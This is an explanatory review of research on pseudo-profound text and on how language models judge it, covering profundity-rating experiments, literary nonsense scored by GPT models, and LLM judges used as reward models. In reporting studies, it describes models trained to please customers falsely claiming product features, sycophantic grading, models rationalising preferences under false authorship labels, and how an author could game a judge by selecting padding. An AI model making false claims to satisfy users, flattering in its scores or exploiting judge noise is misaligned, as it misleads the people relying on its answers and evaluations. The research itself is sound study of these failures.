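# How language models judge pseudo-profound text, and the risks for research done with their help

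## What pseudo-profound text is and how susceptibility to it is measured

Pseudo-profound text is grammatical writing that sounds deep or expert but has no clear meaning. Psychologists call it "pseudo-profound bullshit" and have run experiments on it since 2015. It now also matters for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because people use them to mark essays, review scientific papers, compare research ideas and grade other models' answers. These jobs all depend on telling substance (what a text claims and supports) from style (its wording, framing and layout), and pseudo-profound text is the extreme case because it has almost no substance.

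The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* made "bullshit" a technical term. *On Bullshit* distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, whereas the bullshitter doesn't bother. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who praises the nation's divinely guided founders. The orator isn't trying to deceive anyone about history, but wants the crowd to see a patriot. Frankfurt considers this "indifference to how things really are" the essence of bullshit, so a bullshit statement can be true. Its fault lies in how it was produced, as with a counterfeit that matches the original in every detail.

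Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, studied the audience rather than the speaker. They needed sentences that nobody had meant, and took them from two websites. One shuffles words from the Twitter feed of Deepak Chopra, a best-selling author on spirituality and healing, and puts them into a grammatical frame. The other does the same with a list of grand-sounding words that its author compiled. The results are sentences like "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". The grammar is essential to the effect, because a well-formed sentence implies that somebody wrote it to communicate something, while the same words in a jumbled order are plain gibberish.

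Dalton (2016) questioned whether such sentences really lack meaning in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*. Dalton read the one about wholeness to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade. The friend found it interesting and kept thinking about it after learning that a computer had produced it. Dalton also argued that people gain insight from Zen riddles, which make no literal sense either. Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) replied in *It's still bullshit* that the origin of a sentence settles the question, whatever a reader makes of it. They also reasoned that if some of the sentences held a meaning that thoughtful readers could find, better reasoners should rate the highest-scoring sentences more favorably. Instead, scores on a reasoning test correlated negatively with ratings, at −0.36 for the five highest-rated sentences and −0.23 for the five lowest.

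Someone judging a text usually sees only the words and doesn't know their origin, so an idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen is more useful here. Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020), in *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, follow Cohen in treating bullshit as unclarifiable, meaning that nobody can make it clear to a reader who did not find meaning in it to begin with. Dalton's own readings tend to support this. Dalton's interpretation of the wholeness sentence brings in Buddhist teaching about distraction, and Dalton admits to having no literal interpretation of "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty".

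### The 2015 experiments

Pennycook and colleagues asked participants to read each sentence, think about what it might mean, and rate how profound it was. They defined "profound" as "of deep meaning; of great and broadly inclusive significance". The researchers did not tell participants that a machine had put the words together. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all profound") through 2 ("somewhat"), 3 ("fairly") and 4 ("definitely") to 5 ("very profound"), so any rating above 1 meant that the participant saw some profundity in the sentence.

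Two of the four studies added sentences for comparison. Some were motivational quotations in plain language, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". Others were mundane statements with an obvious meaning, such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". The average ratings were as follows.

| Study | Participants | Pseudo-profound | Motivational | Mundane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 students | 2.6 | – | – |
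| 2 | 187 online workers | 2.46 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 online workers | 2.72 (with real tweets by Chopra) | 3.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 232 online workers | 2.29 | 3.13 | – |

People rate real quotations only slightly higher than random buzzwords, and they overrate the buzzwords. In the first study, 27% of the students gave the random sentences an average rating above 3, and only 18% gave them an average below 2. In the second study, Chopra's actual tweets, which the researchers had picked for their vagueness, were rated slightly higher (2.77) than the random sentences. People who rated the tweets highly also tended to rate the random sentences highly, with a correlation of 0.88.

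Pennycook and colleagues considered two explanations for this susceptibility. Some people may have a bias towards finding meaning in any sentence, which should raise their ratings of all sentences. Or they may fail to notice when meaning is absent, because vagueness that ought to make them look again doesn't, and they assume they can't understand the sentence because it is deep. That should raise their ratings of empty sentences only.

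The evidence for the bias is stronger than the evidence for the failure to notice. In Study 3, 22 of the 114 participants gave unusually high ratings to the mundane statements, and they also rated the nonsense higher than the others did. Across all participants, ratings of nonsense correlated with ratings of quotations, at 0.38 in Study 3 and 0.43 in Study 4. To isolate the failure to notice, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating for nonsense from their average for quotations and called the difference "sensitivity". In Study 3, people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer tended to have higher sensitivity, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.23). In Study 4 the correlation was 0.10, too small to distinguish from chance, and it reached 0.19 only after the researchers excluded everyone who had heard of Chopra.

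A much larger set of data suggests the same thing. *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 46 experiments with more than 13,600 people. People who found the nonsense profound also tended to find motivational and mundane sentences profound. Most participants lived in the United States or Canada, and the experiments used slightly different versions of the scale.

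### Upward bias and discernment

Each explanation corresponds to a quantity that researchers can compute for any judge, human or machine. Upward bias is a tendency to score everything too high. Discernment is the ability to score meaningful or sound text above empty or unsound text, whatever the overall level of the scores.

In an invented example, rater A gives real insights an average of 4.5 and nonsense 3.7, while rater B gives real insights 3.4 and nonsense 2.6. Both raters separate insight from nonsense by 0.8 points, so their discernment is the same, but A's scores are 1.1 points higher for both kinds of text.

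Ranking submissions requires only discernment, but applying a pass mark also requires low bias. If an editor wants the best ten of a hundred submissions, A is as good as B, because adding 1.1 to every score doesn't change their order. If the editor instead accepts everything that scores 3 or more, B lets in the insights and keeps out the nonsense, while A lets in both. Low bias alone is not enough for a pass mark, because a rater C who gives everything a 2 keeps out every insight along with the nonsense.

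Upward bias is easier to correct, at least in principle. An editor who knows that A's scores run 1.1 points high can raise the pass mark to 4.1. This works only while the bias is steady and known and the scale has room left at the top. Severe upward bias reduces discernment because scores cannot go above the maximum. If A's scores rose by another 1.1 points, the nonsense would reach 4.8 but the insights would be capped at 5, so the gap between them would shrink from 0.8 to 0.2.

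Averages also don't show how much scores vary from text to text. Suppose B's scores for each kind of text follow a bell curve around their average. If the standard deviation is 0.2 points, a piece of nonsense will almost never outscore a real insight. If it is 1 point and the averages are unchanged, nonsense will score higher in about 29% of comparisons. Signal-detection theory, the branch of statistics from which Pennycook and colleagues borrowed their idea of sensitivity, therefore divides the gap between the averages by the standard deviation.

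Psychologists still use the simple subtraction as a measure of discernment. *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior* (2018), for instance, applied it to seven empty and seven profound sentences in Swedish. In the 2015 materials, the quotations use plain words and the nonsense uses buzzwords, so a rater who merely dislikes buzzwords would score well without checking for meaning. This weakness matters a good deal when the rater is a machine. Pennycook and colleagues conceded that the comparison sentences should match the nonsense more closely.

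Evans and colleagues made a fairer comparison by replacing the central words in real laws of physics with random entries from a physics glossary. This produced phrases like "total magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon", in fake laws that had the same tone and sentence structure as the real ones. About 900 people rated how truthful each law was, and the real laws averaged 3.01 against 2.75 for the fakes. People who believed more of the fakes also believed more of the real laws (a correlation of 0.62), which is what a general tendency to agree would produce. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that many participants may not have known enough physics, but readers of expert text are often in the same position. Belief in the fake physics also correlated at 0.60 with ratings of the mystical nonsense, so the susceptibility is not limited to spiritual vocabulary.

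### When the reader is a language model

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) reports the first test of language models on the 2015 sentences. Its methods involve few-shot prompts and chains of thought. A prompt is the text that a user gives a model to respond to. A few-shot prompt includes some worked examples of the task, such as three sentences with suitable ratings before the sentence to be rated. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Users can elicit it by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt, and many recent models produce it without being asked.

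How a model judges text also depends on its training. After training a model to predict text, developers commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model towards answers that people rate highly. People compare or score a sample of answers, and developers fit a second model to those ratings to estimate how people would rate new answers. This second model is a reward model, the term for any model whose scores developers use to train another. Developers then use the reward model to score many new answers and adjust the first model towards the ones that score well.

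Whatever misleads the human raters can therefore end up in the finished system. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on truth in language models, claims that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and that none of these encodes truth. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, since raters do mark down the errors they catch, but the errors they cannot catch remain a problem.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model as a shopping assistant in situations where the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Before RLHF, the assistant claimed that the feature was present in 21% of the cases without information and in 12% of the cases where it was absent. After RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, the figures were 85% and 68%. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it still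 represented the facts almost as well as before, but that its claims reflected them much less. These were small models trained with a deliberately short-sighted reward, so the figures do not carry over to commercial chatbots, but they show how rewarding customer satisfaction can lead a model to make false or unsupported claims.

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that someone asks to score, rank or review text, including text by other models. Liang and colleagues used one to label empty rhetoric and other evasions in chatbot answers. Its labels matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least four fifths of the raters agreed. But the raters seldom agreed with each other, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a measure where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the majority view was an unreliable standard for most of the material.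 When developers train a model on an LLM judge's scores, the judge acts as a reward model, and the trained model learns the judge's errors of taste.

Accepting empty text is a different failing from producing it. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argued that "bullshit", in Frankfurt's sense, describes chatbots' false output better than the usual terms for error do. They separated "hard" bullshit, which requires an attempt to deceive, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. Liang and colleagues go further and treat AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, against critics who hold that a model has no beliefs and that only its designers' intentions count. This dispute concerns models as authors, and a model that writes empty text could still rate other people's empty text poorly.

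Sycophancy means that a model agrees with or flatters the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. If a user pastes in an essay and the model gives it a high mark, that single exchange can't show whether the cause is sycophancy or upward bias. Changing the stated author can separate the two. A sycophantic model lowers the mark when the user attributes the same essay to a rival, while a model with upward bias gives high marks to anybody's essay, good or bad. Discernment may be intact in either case. For example, a sycophantic model may praise a poor essay to its author and still rank a set of anonymous essays soundly.

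## Rating the profundity of meaningless sentences

In 2023, Herrera-Berg and colleagues gave the 2015 sentences to six language models, with the same instructions that people had received. Most of the models rated the nonsense as more profound than people had. The strongest of the six was GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The others were much smaller models that anyone could download: Flan-T5 XL, Vicuna 13B, Tk-Instruct 11B and two versions of Meta's Llama-2 13B, only one of which had gone through RLHF. (The B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts.) Newer models have long since replaced all six, but the results still show how a general finding that models overestimate profundity can cover several different errors.

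### The experiment

The researchers used five sets of sentences, three of them pseudo-profound with 30 sentences each. The original pseudo-profound set came from the second of the 2015 studies and combined 20 machine-generated sentences with ten of Deepak Chopra's tweets. They collected another 30 sentences from the same sources, and made 30 more by replacing random nouns in the original set with related words. For comparison, they added ten mundane statements and ten motivational quotations from the 2015 studies.

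By 2023 the original sentences had been online for years, along with articles calling them nonsense, so a model could have learned during training that they were meaningless. The new sentences help to address this objection, because the models rated them much like the old ones. The researchers left the new sentences out of the main analysis.

At least one of the supposedly meaningless sentences has a meaning, though. The paper's example of a noun-swapped sentence, "Forgiveness means letting go of the hope for a better past", makes a clear and rather sensible point, so a high rating for a sentence like that is not a mistake.

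Each model rated the sentences 20 times in each experiment, because its output varies from run to run. The researchers tried two temperature settings, which control how much the output varies, and found no significant difference between them. They also tried ten different prompts. The model had to reply with a single token (a word or a piece of a word), which the researchers read as a rating from 1 to 5.

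### Where the 3.70 comes from

The pseudo-profound sentences received an average profundity rating of 3.70, most likely from GPT-4 alone, compared with 2.56 from people. The paper attributes the 3.70 to "LLMs", which could be read as an average across models, but its methods section states that the main text gives statistics for GPT-4 only.

The human figure combines ratings of machine-made sentences and Chopra's tweets from the second 2015 study. Using the averages from the other 2015 samples instead would not come close to closing the 1.14-point gap.

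Individual people vary more than these samples do. Pennycook and colleagues' published results imply a standard deviation of about 0.77 points in people's average ratings, which puts GPT-4 roughly one and a half standard deviations above the human mean. If people's averages follow a bell curve, about one person in fifteen had an average at least as high as GPT-4's.

Herrera-Berg and colleagues also compared the averages with the scale's midpoint of 3, and treated anything below it as a judgment that a sentence is not profound. By that standard, people detected the nonsense and GPT-4 didn't. But any rating above 1 credits a sentence with some profundity, so people, who averaged 2.56, made the same mistake as GPT-4 to a lesser degree.

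### Too high for everything, or only for nonsense

The researchers tested whether each model's ratings differed from people's overall, and whether the difference depended on the kind of sentence. The results varied a good deal between models.

| Model | Overall level compared with people | Does the difference depend on the kind of sentence? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Higher | No clear sign of it (p = 0.39) |
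| Llama-2 13B | Higher | Yes, largest for nonsense |
| Llama-2 13B with RLHF | Higher | Yes, largest for nonsense |
| Vicuna 13B | Higher | Yes, too high for nonsense only |
| Flan-T5 XL | No clear difference (p = 0.52) | Yes, too high for nonsense only |
| Tk-Instruct 11B | Lower | Yes, and it underrated the quotations |

GPT-4 scored all three kinds of sentence too high, by a similar amount. It put them in the same order as people did, with mundane statements at the bottom and motivational quotations at the top, so anyone who only wanted to rank the sentences could have used its scores unadjusted. The evidence that it overrated all three equally is not very strong, however, because the test had only ten mundane statements and ten quotations and could have missed a moderate difference.

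Matching people's discernment does not mean much here either, because in the 2015 study that included all three kinds of sentence, people's ratings of quotations and nonsense differed by only a third of a point.

Flan-T5's scores, by contrast, were about right overall but too high for the nonsense, which is a failure of discernment. Lowering all its scores by a fixed amount would not help, because the scores for real quotations would drop too. Vicuna and both versions of Llama-2 gave scores that were too high overall and overrated the nonsense even more, so a fixed reduction would correct only part of their error.

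Tk-Instruct gave low scores to the quotations as well as the nonsense, so its scores are no evidence that it recognized empty sentences. It might look like the best judge of the six if the test had contained only nonsense. Its developers had trained it on more than 1,600 tasks, including some that involved detecting violations of common sense, and Herrera-Berg and colleagues suspect that this training made it overcautious.

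They also checked whether models and people agreed about individual sentences. After allowing for the kind of sentence, a model rating one point higher went with a human rating only 0.15 points higher. The relationship is real but weak, though they call it strong in the paper's introduction. Models and people agreed mostly about the three broad categories, which differ in vocabulary and topic as well as in depth.

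A uniform shift like GPT-4's may also have little to do with profundity. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three models filled in a standard personality questionnaire. Such questionnaires include opposing statements, so a person who agrees with all of them is agreeing out of habit. The models showed this habit by up to 1.5 points on the scale, more than GPT-4's excess of 1.14. The profundity test has no reversed questions, so it can't distinguish a high opinion of nonsense from a habit of giving high scores. A simple check would be to ask the same model how empty each sentence is. If it gave high scores to that question too, the habit would be the better explanation.

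### What the prompts changed

Only two of the ten prompts, both few-shot, brought GPT-4's ratings of nonsense down to human levels. One gave a single example, "This life is nothing short of a summoning rekindling of karmic complexity", and the other gave three sentences of that type. With either prompt, GPT-4's average rating for nonsense fell below 3 and no longer differed significantly from the human average. Its ratings of mundane statements and quotations did not change significantly.

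GPT-4's scores now separated quotations from nonsense by about a point more than before, and probably by more than people's scores do. This is more than a correction of upward bias, which would have lowered the scores for all three kinds of sentence. GPT-4 evidently had some way of telling quotations from nonsense that it did not use under the standard instructions.

However, the prompts also labeled the examples "pseudo-profound bullshit" and explained that the words, put together in this way, had no meaning. The experiment can't show whether the examples, the label or the explanation changed GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 may also have given lower ratings to any sentence whose vocabulary resembled that of the examples. This would have been enough to distinguish the meaningless sentences from the real quotations, which use plain words.

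Comparing the warned models with human levels flatters the models, because nobody had warned the people who rated the sentences in 2015 that some were nonsense. In practice, users can give such a warning only if they already suspect the text and know what kind of nonsense to warn about. The smaller models responded less to these warnings and continued to overrate the nonsense.

Explicit criteria may also have helped in other work. Liang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini as an LLM judge and gave it a prompt that described each kind of evasion in detail.

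With the remaining seven prompts, Herrera-Berg and colleagues tried to make the models reason before answering. In one, they simply asked for step-by-step thinking. In the other six, they asked the model to compare each sentence with mundane statements, motivational quotations or both, and to rate it low or high accordingly. None of these prompts significantly changed GPT-4's ratings of nonsense. The researchers suggest that the task depends on knowledge of the world, which reasoning cannot supply.

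A simpler explanation is that the models could not write out their reasoning before answering. A chain of thought helps by giving the model written steps to build on, but the models had to answer with a single token, so GPT-4 could not write any of the steps that the prompt asked for. One of the prompts also mistakenly called a motivational quotation "this mundane sentence" after offering it as the standard for a high rating.

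The experiment therefore shows that asking a model to think carefully has no effect when it has no room to reason before answering. It provides little evidence about recent models that write long chains of thought first, although AFP's *ChatGPT gives high rank to meaningless sentences, sparking academic concern* (2026) reports a finding that reasoning did not stop GPT models from praising literary nonsense.

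### Whether RLHF caused the bias

The version of Llama-2 with RLHF rated every kind of sentence higher than the version without it. Herrera-Berg and colleagues call this a hint that RLHF makes models too credulous, and they state the point more firmly in their abstract. The idea is plausible, because people may prefer a chatbot that responds warmly to whatever they show it. But the evidence comes from only one pair of models. Repeating the ratings 20 times can establish that these two models differ, but not that RLHF would have the same effect on another model.

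Even the two models in this pair differ in more than RLHF. Meta also trained the chat version on example conversations before applying RLHF, and that step alone could have raised the ratings. The version without RLHF was trained only to predict text, so its "rating" was a prediction of which number would come next in a document, and it may not have processed the scale as an instruction.

The other results suggest that RLHF cannot be the main cause. Llama-2 without RLHF already rated the sentences much higher than people did and inflated its ratings of nonsense in particular. Flan-T5, which was also developed without RLHF, overrated nonsense too. At most, RLHF added to an existing bias. It also seems to have raised the scores without reducing discernment. The share of the variation that depended on the kind of sentence was slightly smaller with RLHF (0.09) than without it (0.13), but scores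 close to the top of the scale could produce the same pattern.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to test the same model after each stage of its training and repeat this for several model families.

### Whether abstract vocabulary explains the ratings

Ratings alone can't show why a model scores nonsense highly. The model may not represent any difference between nonsense and insight, or it may represent the difference but give a rating that doesn't reflect it. In *Mapping ‘Profundity’ in LLMs* (2026), Finn Thomas looked inside a model to find out why. Thomas did the study as a student at the University of Newcastle in Australia, on a summer research scholarship.

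Thomas assembled 600 statements in three equal groups. The profound ones were quotations from writers such as Sophocles, Tolstoy and Woolf. A generator produced the pseudo-profound ones by inserting about 500 grand-sounding terms into 130 sentence templates, with results like "Our inner self reveals itself as the doorway to compassion". Thomas wrote the mundane ones, plain observations about markers drying out and plants wilting, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

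When Llama-3 8B processes a statement, it turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. Thomas used the base model, which has had no RLHF, and averaged the lists for each statement. Statements that the model processes in similar ways have similar averages. A simple classifier then learned to sort the statements into the three groups from these averages alone, and got 98.33% of them right. It misclassified only two statements, both real quotations, labelling one as nonsense and the other as mundane.

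The classifier could have achieved this near-perfect separation by style alone. Thomas found that the quotations use much more common words than the nonsense does. The difference is 0.69 on a logarithmic scale, which makes the words about five times as common on average. Given how much the statements vary, picking the sentence with the more common words would identify the real quotation in about nine pairs out of ten. The generator also had fewer templates than it produced sentences, so some templates must have appeared in both training and testing. Thomas acknowledges that differences in style between literary quotations and generated sentences may account for some of the separation.

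Thomas also compressed the 4,096 numbers into a three-dimensional map that keeps similar statements close together. The mundane statements formed their own group, while the quotations and the nonsense were next to each other and partly overlapped. The map's main dimension had a correlation of 0.66 with concreteness, the degree to which words refer to things people can see or touch. On a five-point scale of concreteness, the mundane statements averaged 3.04, the quotations 2.47 and the nonsense 2.41. Thomas concludes that the model encodes features that tend to accompany profundity, such as abstract vocabulary, but not profundity itself.

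If ratings depend on the same features, nonsense would score highly because it shares its abstract vocabulary with real insight. This could explain why Flan-T5 and Vicuna overrated only the nonsense, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 overrated the concrete, mundane statements by a similar amount. GPT-4 also ranked plainly worded quotations above sentences full of abstractions, so it must have used something besides abstractness. Thomas never asked Llama-3 to rate profundity, so the link between the map and any model's ratings remains a guess.

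For the version of Llama-3 with RLHF, Thomas used a different method, asking the model to rate the similarity of pairs of statements from 0 to 100. The 180 statements required 32,400 comparisons. A map drawn from these ratings showed more overlap between the groups than the base model's map, and Thomas suggests that RLHF may blur the line between profound and pseudo-profound text. In a blog post for the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (AMSI), Thomas omits the "may" and says that the groups became harder to separate after training on human feedback.

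But this comparison changes the measure as well as the model. One map shows the numbers inside a model, and the other shows a model's answers to a question about similarity, which are a much coarser measure. The overlap could have increased even if RLHF had changed nothing, so the study adds little to the case against RLHF. A fair test would have compared the internal numbers of both versions.

### Tests on newer models

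Nobody appears to have repeated the profundity ratings on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest experiment, *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) asked six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate the credibility of two empty New-Age statements from 1 to 7. The statements had lines like "It is in refining that we are guided", and Guan attributed each one to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. A sample of 301 people gave the statements an average rating of 4.34 when they were attributed to the physicist and 3.69 when they were attributed to the spiritual leader.

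Answering as themselves, all six models rated the same statements as more profound coming from the spiritual leader than from the physicist. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-27B gave the statements the minimum score of 1 every time the physicist was the speaker, and between 4 and 7 when the spiritual leader was. Guan then replaced the New-Age terms with physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", which left the statements just as meaningless. Four models now rated the physicist higher, one rated the two speakers equally, and Llama still rated the spiritual leader slightly higher.

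A judge scoring these statements for meaning would give them the same low mark whoever the speaker was. The models seem to have scored how well the words suited the speaker, which is a defensible reading of "credible" but doesn't measure whether the words mean anything. Guan's experiment can't measure discernment because it included no meaningful statements for comparison. It also used only two statements for each vocabulary. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length.

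Newer models do not always overrate odd sentences. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked people and two small models, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, how much sense 200 strange sentences made, such as "The date was a bus". The models gave lower scores than people did. This may be partly because the people alternated between judging a sentence alone and judging it within a short story, which could have led them to imagine a setting for every sentence.

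The same two models were good at inventing such settings. Both human raters gave "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" the lowest possible score, then a 6 out of 7 after reading a model's explanation. One explanation was that flashes of lightning made the objects in a portrait appear to run. With the models' explanations attached, the average human rating rose from just under 4 to more than 5. The models could find a meaning when asked for one, but gave low ratings when asked whether a sentence made sense. Asking how profound a sentence is assumes that there is some meaning to find, which may push a model towards a generous rating. Asking models to rate the same sentences for both profundity and sense would test this, but neither experiment did so.

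Models can also miss real meaning. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, collected more than 1,200 jokes and paradoxes that look absurd but make a point, such as "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise". They asked models to tell these from ordinary sentences and pure nonsense. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 81.67% of the time, and models often dismissed the jokes as shallow nonsense. Warning a model about empty text could make this error more common. The few-shot experiment would not have revealed this, because its motivational quotations are easy to understand and don't look like nonsense.

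## Scoring literary nonsense

The 2015 sentences and their successors are short and mostly mystical in tone, but Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found a similar problem in fiction. In August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, he reported that the model wrote passages that sounded literary but made no sense. Other models, including Anthropic's Claude, praised these passages as literature. Heilig suspected that OpenAI had in effect trained GPT-5 to write for other models rather than for people.

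Praise for a finished passage can't show what a model likes about it, since even a senseless story may contain good lines. In March 2026, Heilig reported a more controlled test, in which the text changed step by step.

### A plain scene made stranger

According to AFP, Heilig started with this scene: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." Later versions were increasingly far-fetched and used words from categories such as body parts, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, then the company's newest, rated each version out of 10 for literary quality, and Heilig repeated the tests many times.

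The most extreme versions had almost no meaning left. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash, eschaton pooling in existential void". Götterdämmerung is Wagner's opera about the downfall of the gods, the eschaton is the end of the world, and a cryptographic hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The words are grand or technical, but the sentence makes no sense because nothing can bleed through a hash, and the man in the street no longer appears.

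The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with their reasoning features switched on. AFP gives no scores, so it is unclear how large the gap was or whether reasoning narrowed it.

Upward bias alone can't explain this result, because it would have raised the plain scene's score too. Sycophancy is also an unlikely explanation, because the same user submitted both texts. Something in the nonsense itself must have led the models to score it higher.

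The models may have preferred the extreme version for its style rather than for being nonsense, since it differs from the plain scene in vocabulary, imagery and sentence structure as well as in meaning. The plain scene is three flat statements, so a low mark for it is reasonable. A fair test of discernment would compare the nonsense with an equally ornate version that makes sense. Some of Heilig's milder rewrites may have been like that, in which case their scores would be more informative than those of the plain scene or the extreme version.

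A high mark for literary quality is also partly defensible, because a text can have literary quality without making literal sense. Many admired poems don't make literal sense. "Photons whispering prayers", from the same extreme version, could be a metaphor for light in a quiet place. A model that took the text for experimental poetry might give it a high mark while recognizing that nobody could say what happens in it. Asking for a second score, for how clearly the text conveys what happens, would show whether the models had recognized this.

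Researchers already use models from this family to judge fiction. *SAGE* (2026) describes a scoring system in which GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, assessed 100 stories: 50 from the literary canon, 30 from pulp fiction and 20 by language models. Its prompts require the judge to cite evidence from the text for every score. This rule discourages praise for things that aren't in the text, but it would not necessarily prevent high scores for Heilig's nonsense, which has plenty of striking phrases to cite.

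### Nonsense inside an argument

Heilig also added nonsense to arguments and asked the models to evaluate them. AFP reports that the additions could influence the responses positively or negatively. This matters more for research than the literary scores do, because a reviewer can ignore how a model rates fiction but not how it evaluates an argument.

Adding gibberish to an argument should not raise its score, but whether it should lower the score depends on what the model has to rate. If the model is rating the whole text, it should probably mark it down for the padding. If it is rating only the reasoning, the score should stay the same, because the gibberish neither supports nor undermines the conclusion.

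Shifts in both directions are also harder to correct than upward bias. Suppose a model gives a sound argument 7 and a weak one 6. If padding lowers the first score and raises the second by a point each, the weak argument scores higher. An editor can't fix this by raising the pass mark, because the order is wrong. An editor could allow for the shifts if their direction depended on something visible, such as the topic, but otherwise the padding acts as noise and reduces discernment.

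An author with access to the same model could exploit this noise. Suppose the score change from a random piece of padding has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a point. An author who tries ten pieces and keeps the highest-scoring one will gain about three quarters of a point on average, without improving the argument or needing to know why that piece worked.

Heilig told AFP that the more aesthetics developers bring into AI agents, systems that act on their own, the more they will have "agents that seem irrational to us human beings". He says his experiment "definitely shows" this, but the models in it only evaluated text. They might also act oddly on the basis of such evaluations, but the experiment did not test this.

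### Making good prose worse

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) took five admired passages of prose and damaged them, rewriting each by hand in six ways. The passages came from Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*, F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby* and George Orwell's *1984*. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored the originals and the rewrites out of 10 in five separate runs. A second reasoning model, Qwen's QwQ, scored them once.

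*Beloved* opens with "124 was spiteful. Full of a baby's venom." Simplifying the vocabulary changed this to "124 was mean. Full of a baby's anger." Making all the changes together produced "The house was bad. It had bad feelings." The average losses were as follows:

| Change to the passage | Points lost with DeepSeek R1 | Points lost with QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 | 0.60 |
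| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

These models clearly don't rate everything highly. Fancy words also seem to have little effect on their scores, which fits poorly with a simple reading of Heilig's result. If rare vocabulary alone had raised the scores, removing it should have lowered them by more than half a point.

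The two results can both be right. The models are different, and replacing "spiteful" with "mean" is a much smaller change than adding Götterdämmerung to a rainy street. Heilig's plain scene also consists of short, uniform sentences, much like the ones Moëll produced by flattening rhythm and structure, so its low score may be due more to its sentences than to its vocabulary.

Fame may have kept scores up for the passages with simpler words. In a related test on 30 texts, DeepSeek named the author or the work for four of the five literary texts, and "124 was mean" is still easy to recognize as *Beloved*. Moëll also had the model score new passages that imitated five famous authors. These averaged 7.8, against 9.3 for the originals, but imitations are likely to be worse than the originals, so the gap can't be attributed to fame alone.

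Moëll argues that a model that merely recognized famous passages would also have given the damaged versions high scores. This argument is only partly convincing, because heavy damage also makes a passage harder to recognize. A model that scored by reputation might well give "The house was bad" a low mark because it no longer sounded like Morrison.

Five passages is also a very small sample. Woolf's lost 5.7 points when Moëll made the voice neutral, while Orwell's lost only 0.4. Without Woolf's passage, DeepSeek's average loss would have been about 1.5 points instead of 2.34. Fitzgerald's passage, which lost 6.2 points, has a similar influence on the figure for sentence structure. The finding about vocabulary depends less on any one passage, since all five lost little.

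None of the six changes was meant to remove a passage's meaning. In the worst version of *Beloved*, the house is still bad and the women still know it. Moëll therefore tested whether models can tell good prose from dull prose, while Heilig asked whether they notice when prose is empty. Another kind of rewrite would connect the two experiments by keeping Woolf's rhythm and sentence structure but swapping the nouns until the sentences mean nothing. If the scores hardly fell, that would be strong evidence that the models score style regardless of whether the text makes sense.

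Moëll's results also suggest why reasoning may not help. DeepSeek's written reasoning often listed "precise vocabulary" as a strength of the best texts, yet simplifying the vocabulary barely changed its scores. Its reasoning was also 25% longer for texts it misclassified, such as journalism it labeled as literature. The extra reasoning did not correct these errors, although the texts may have been harder to classify.

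*The human-authorship halo* (2025) reports a related problem in fourteen models that chose between literary passages and explained their choices. They chose an AI-written passage 25.8 percentage points more often when its label credited a human than when the label was correct. In its explanations, a model could praise a feature under one label and criticize it under the other. A model can evidently use its reasoning to defend an impression. If Heilig's models did this, thinking for longer would have given them more reasons to admire the nonsense without making them check whether it meant anything.

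### Whether training explains the taste

Heilig's explanation for GPT-5's prose is that OpenAI used LLM judges to train the model, those judges rewarded literary-sounding nonsense, and GPT-5 learned to produce it. A model can pick up errors in a judge's taste this way. Heilig's tests support the claim about the judges' preferences, because they show that models do reward such text. But Heilig only inferred from the result that OpenAI used LLM judges and that this training caused GPT-5's style.

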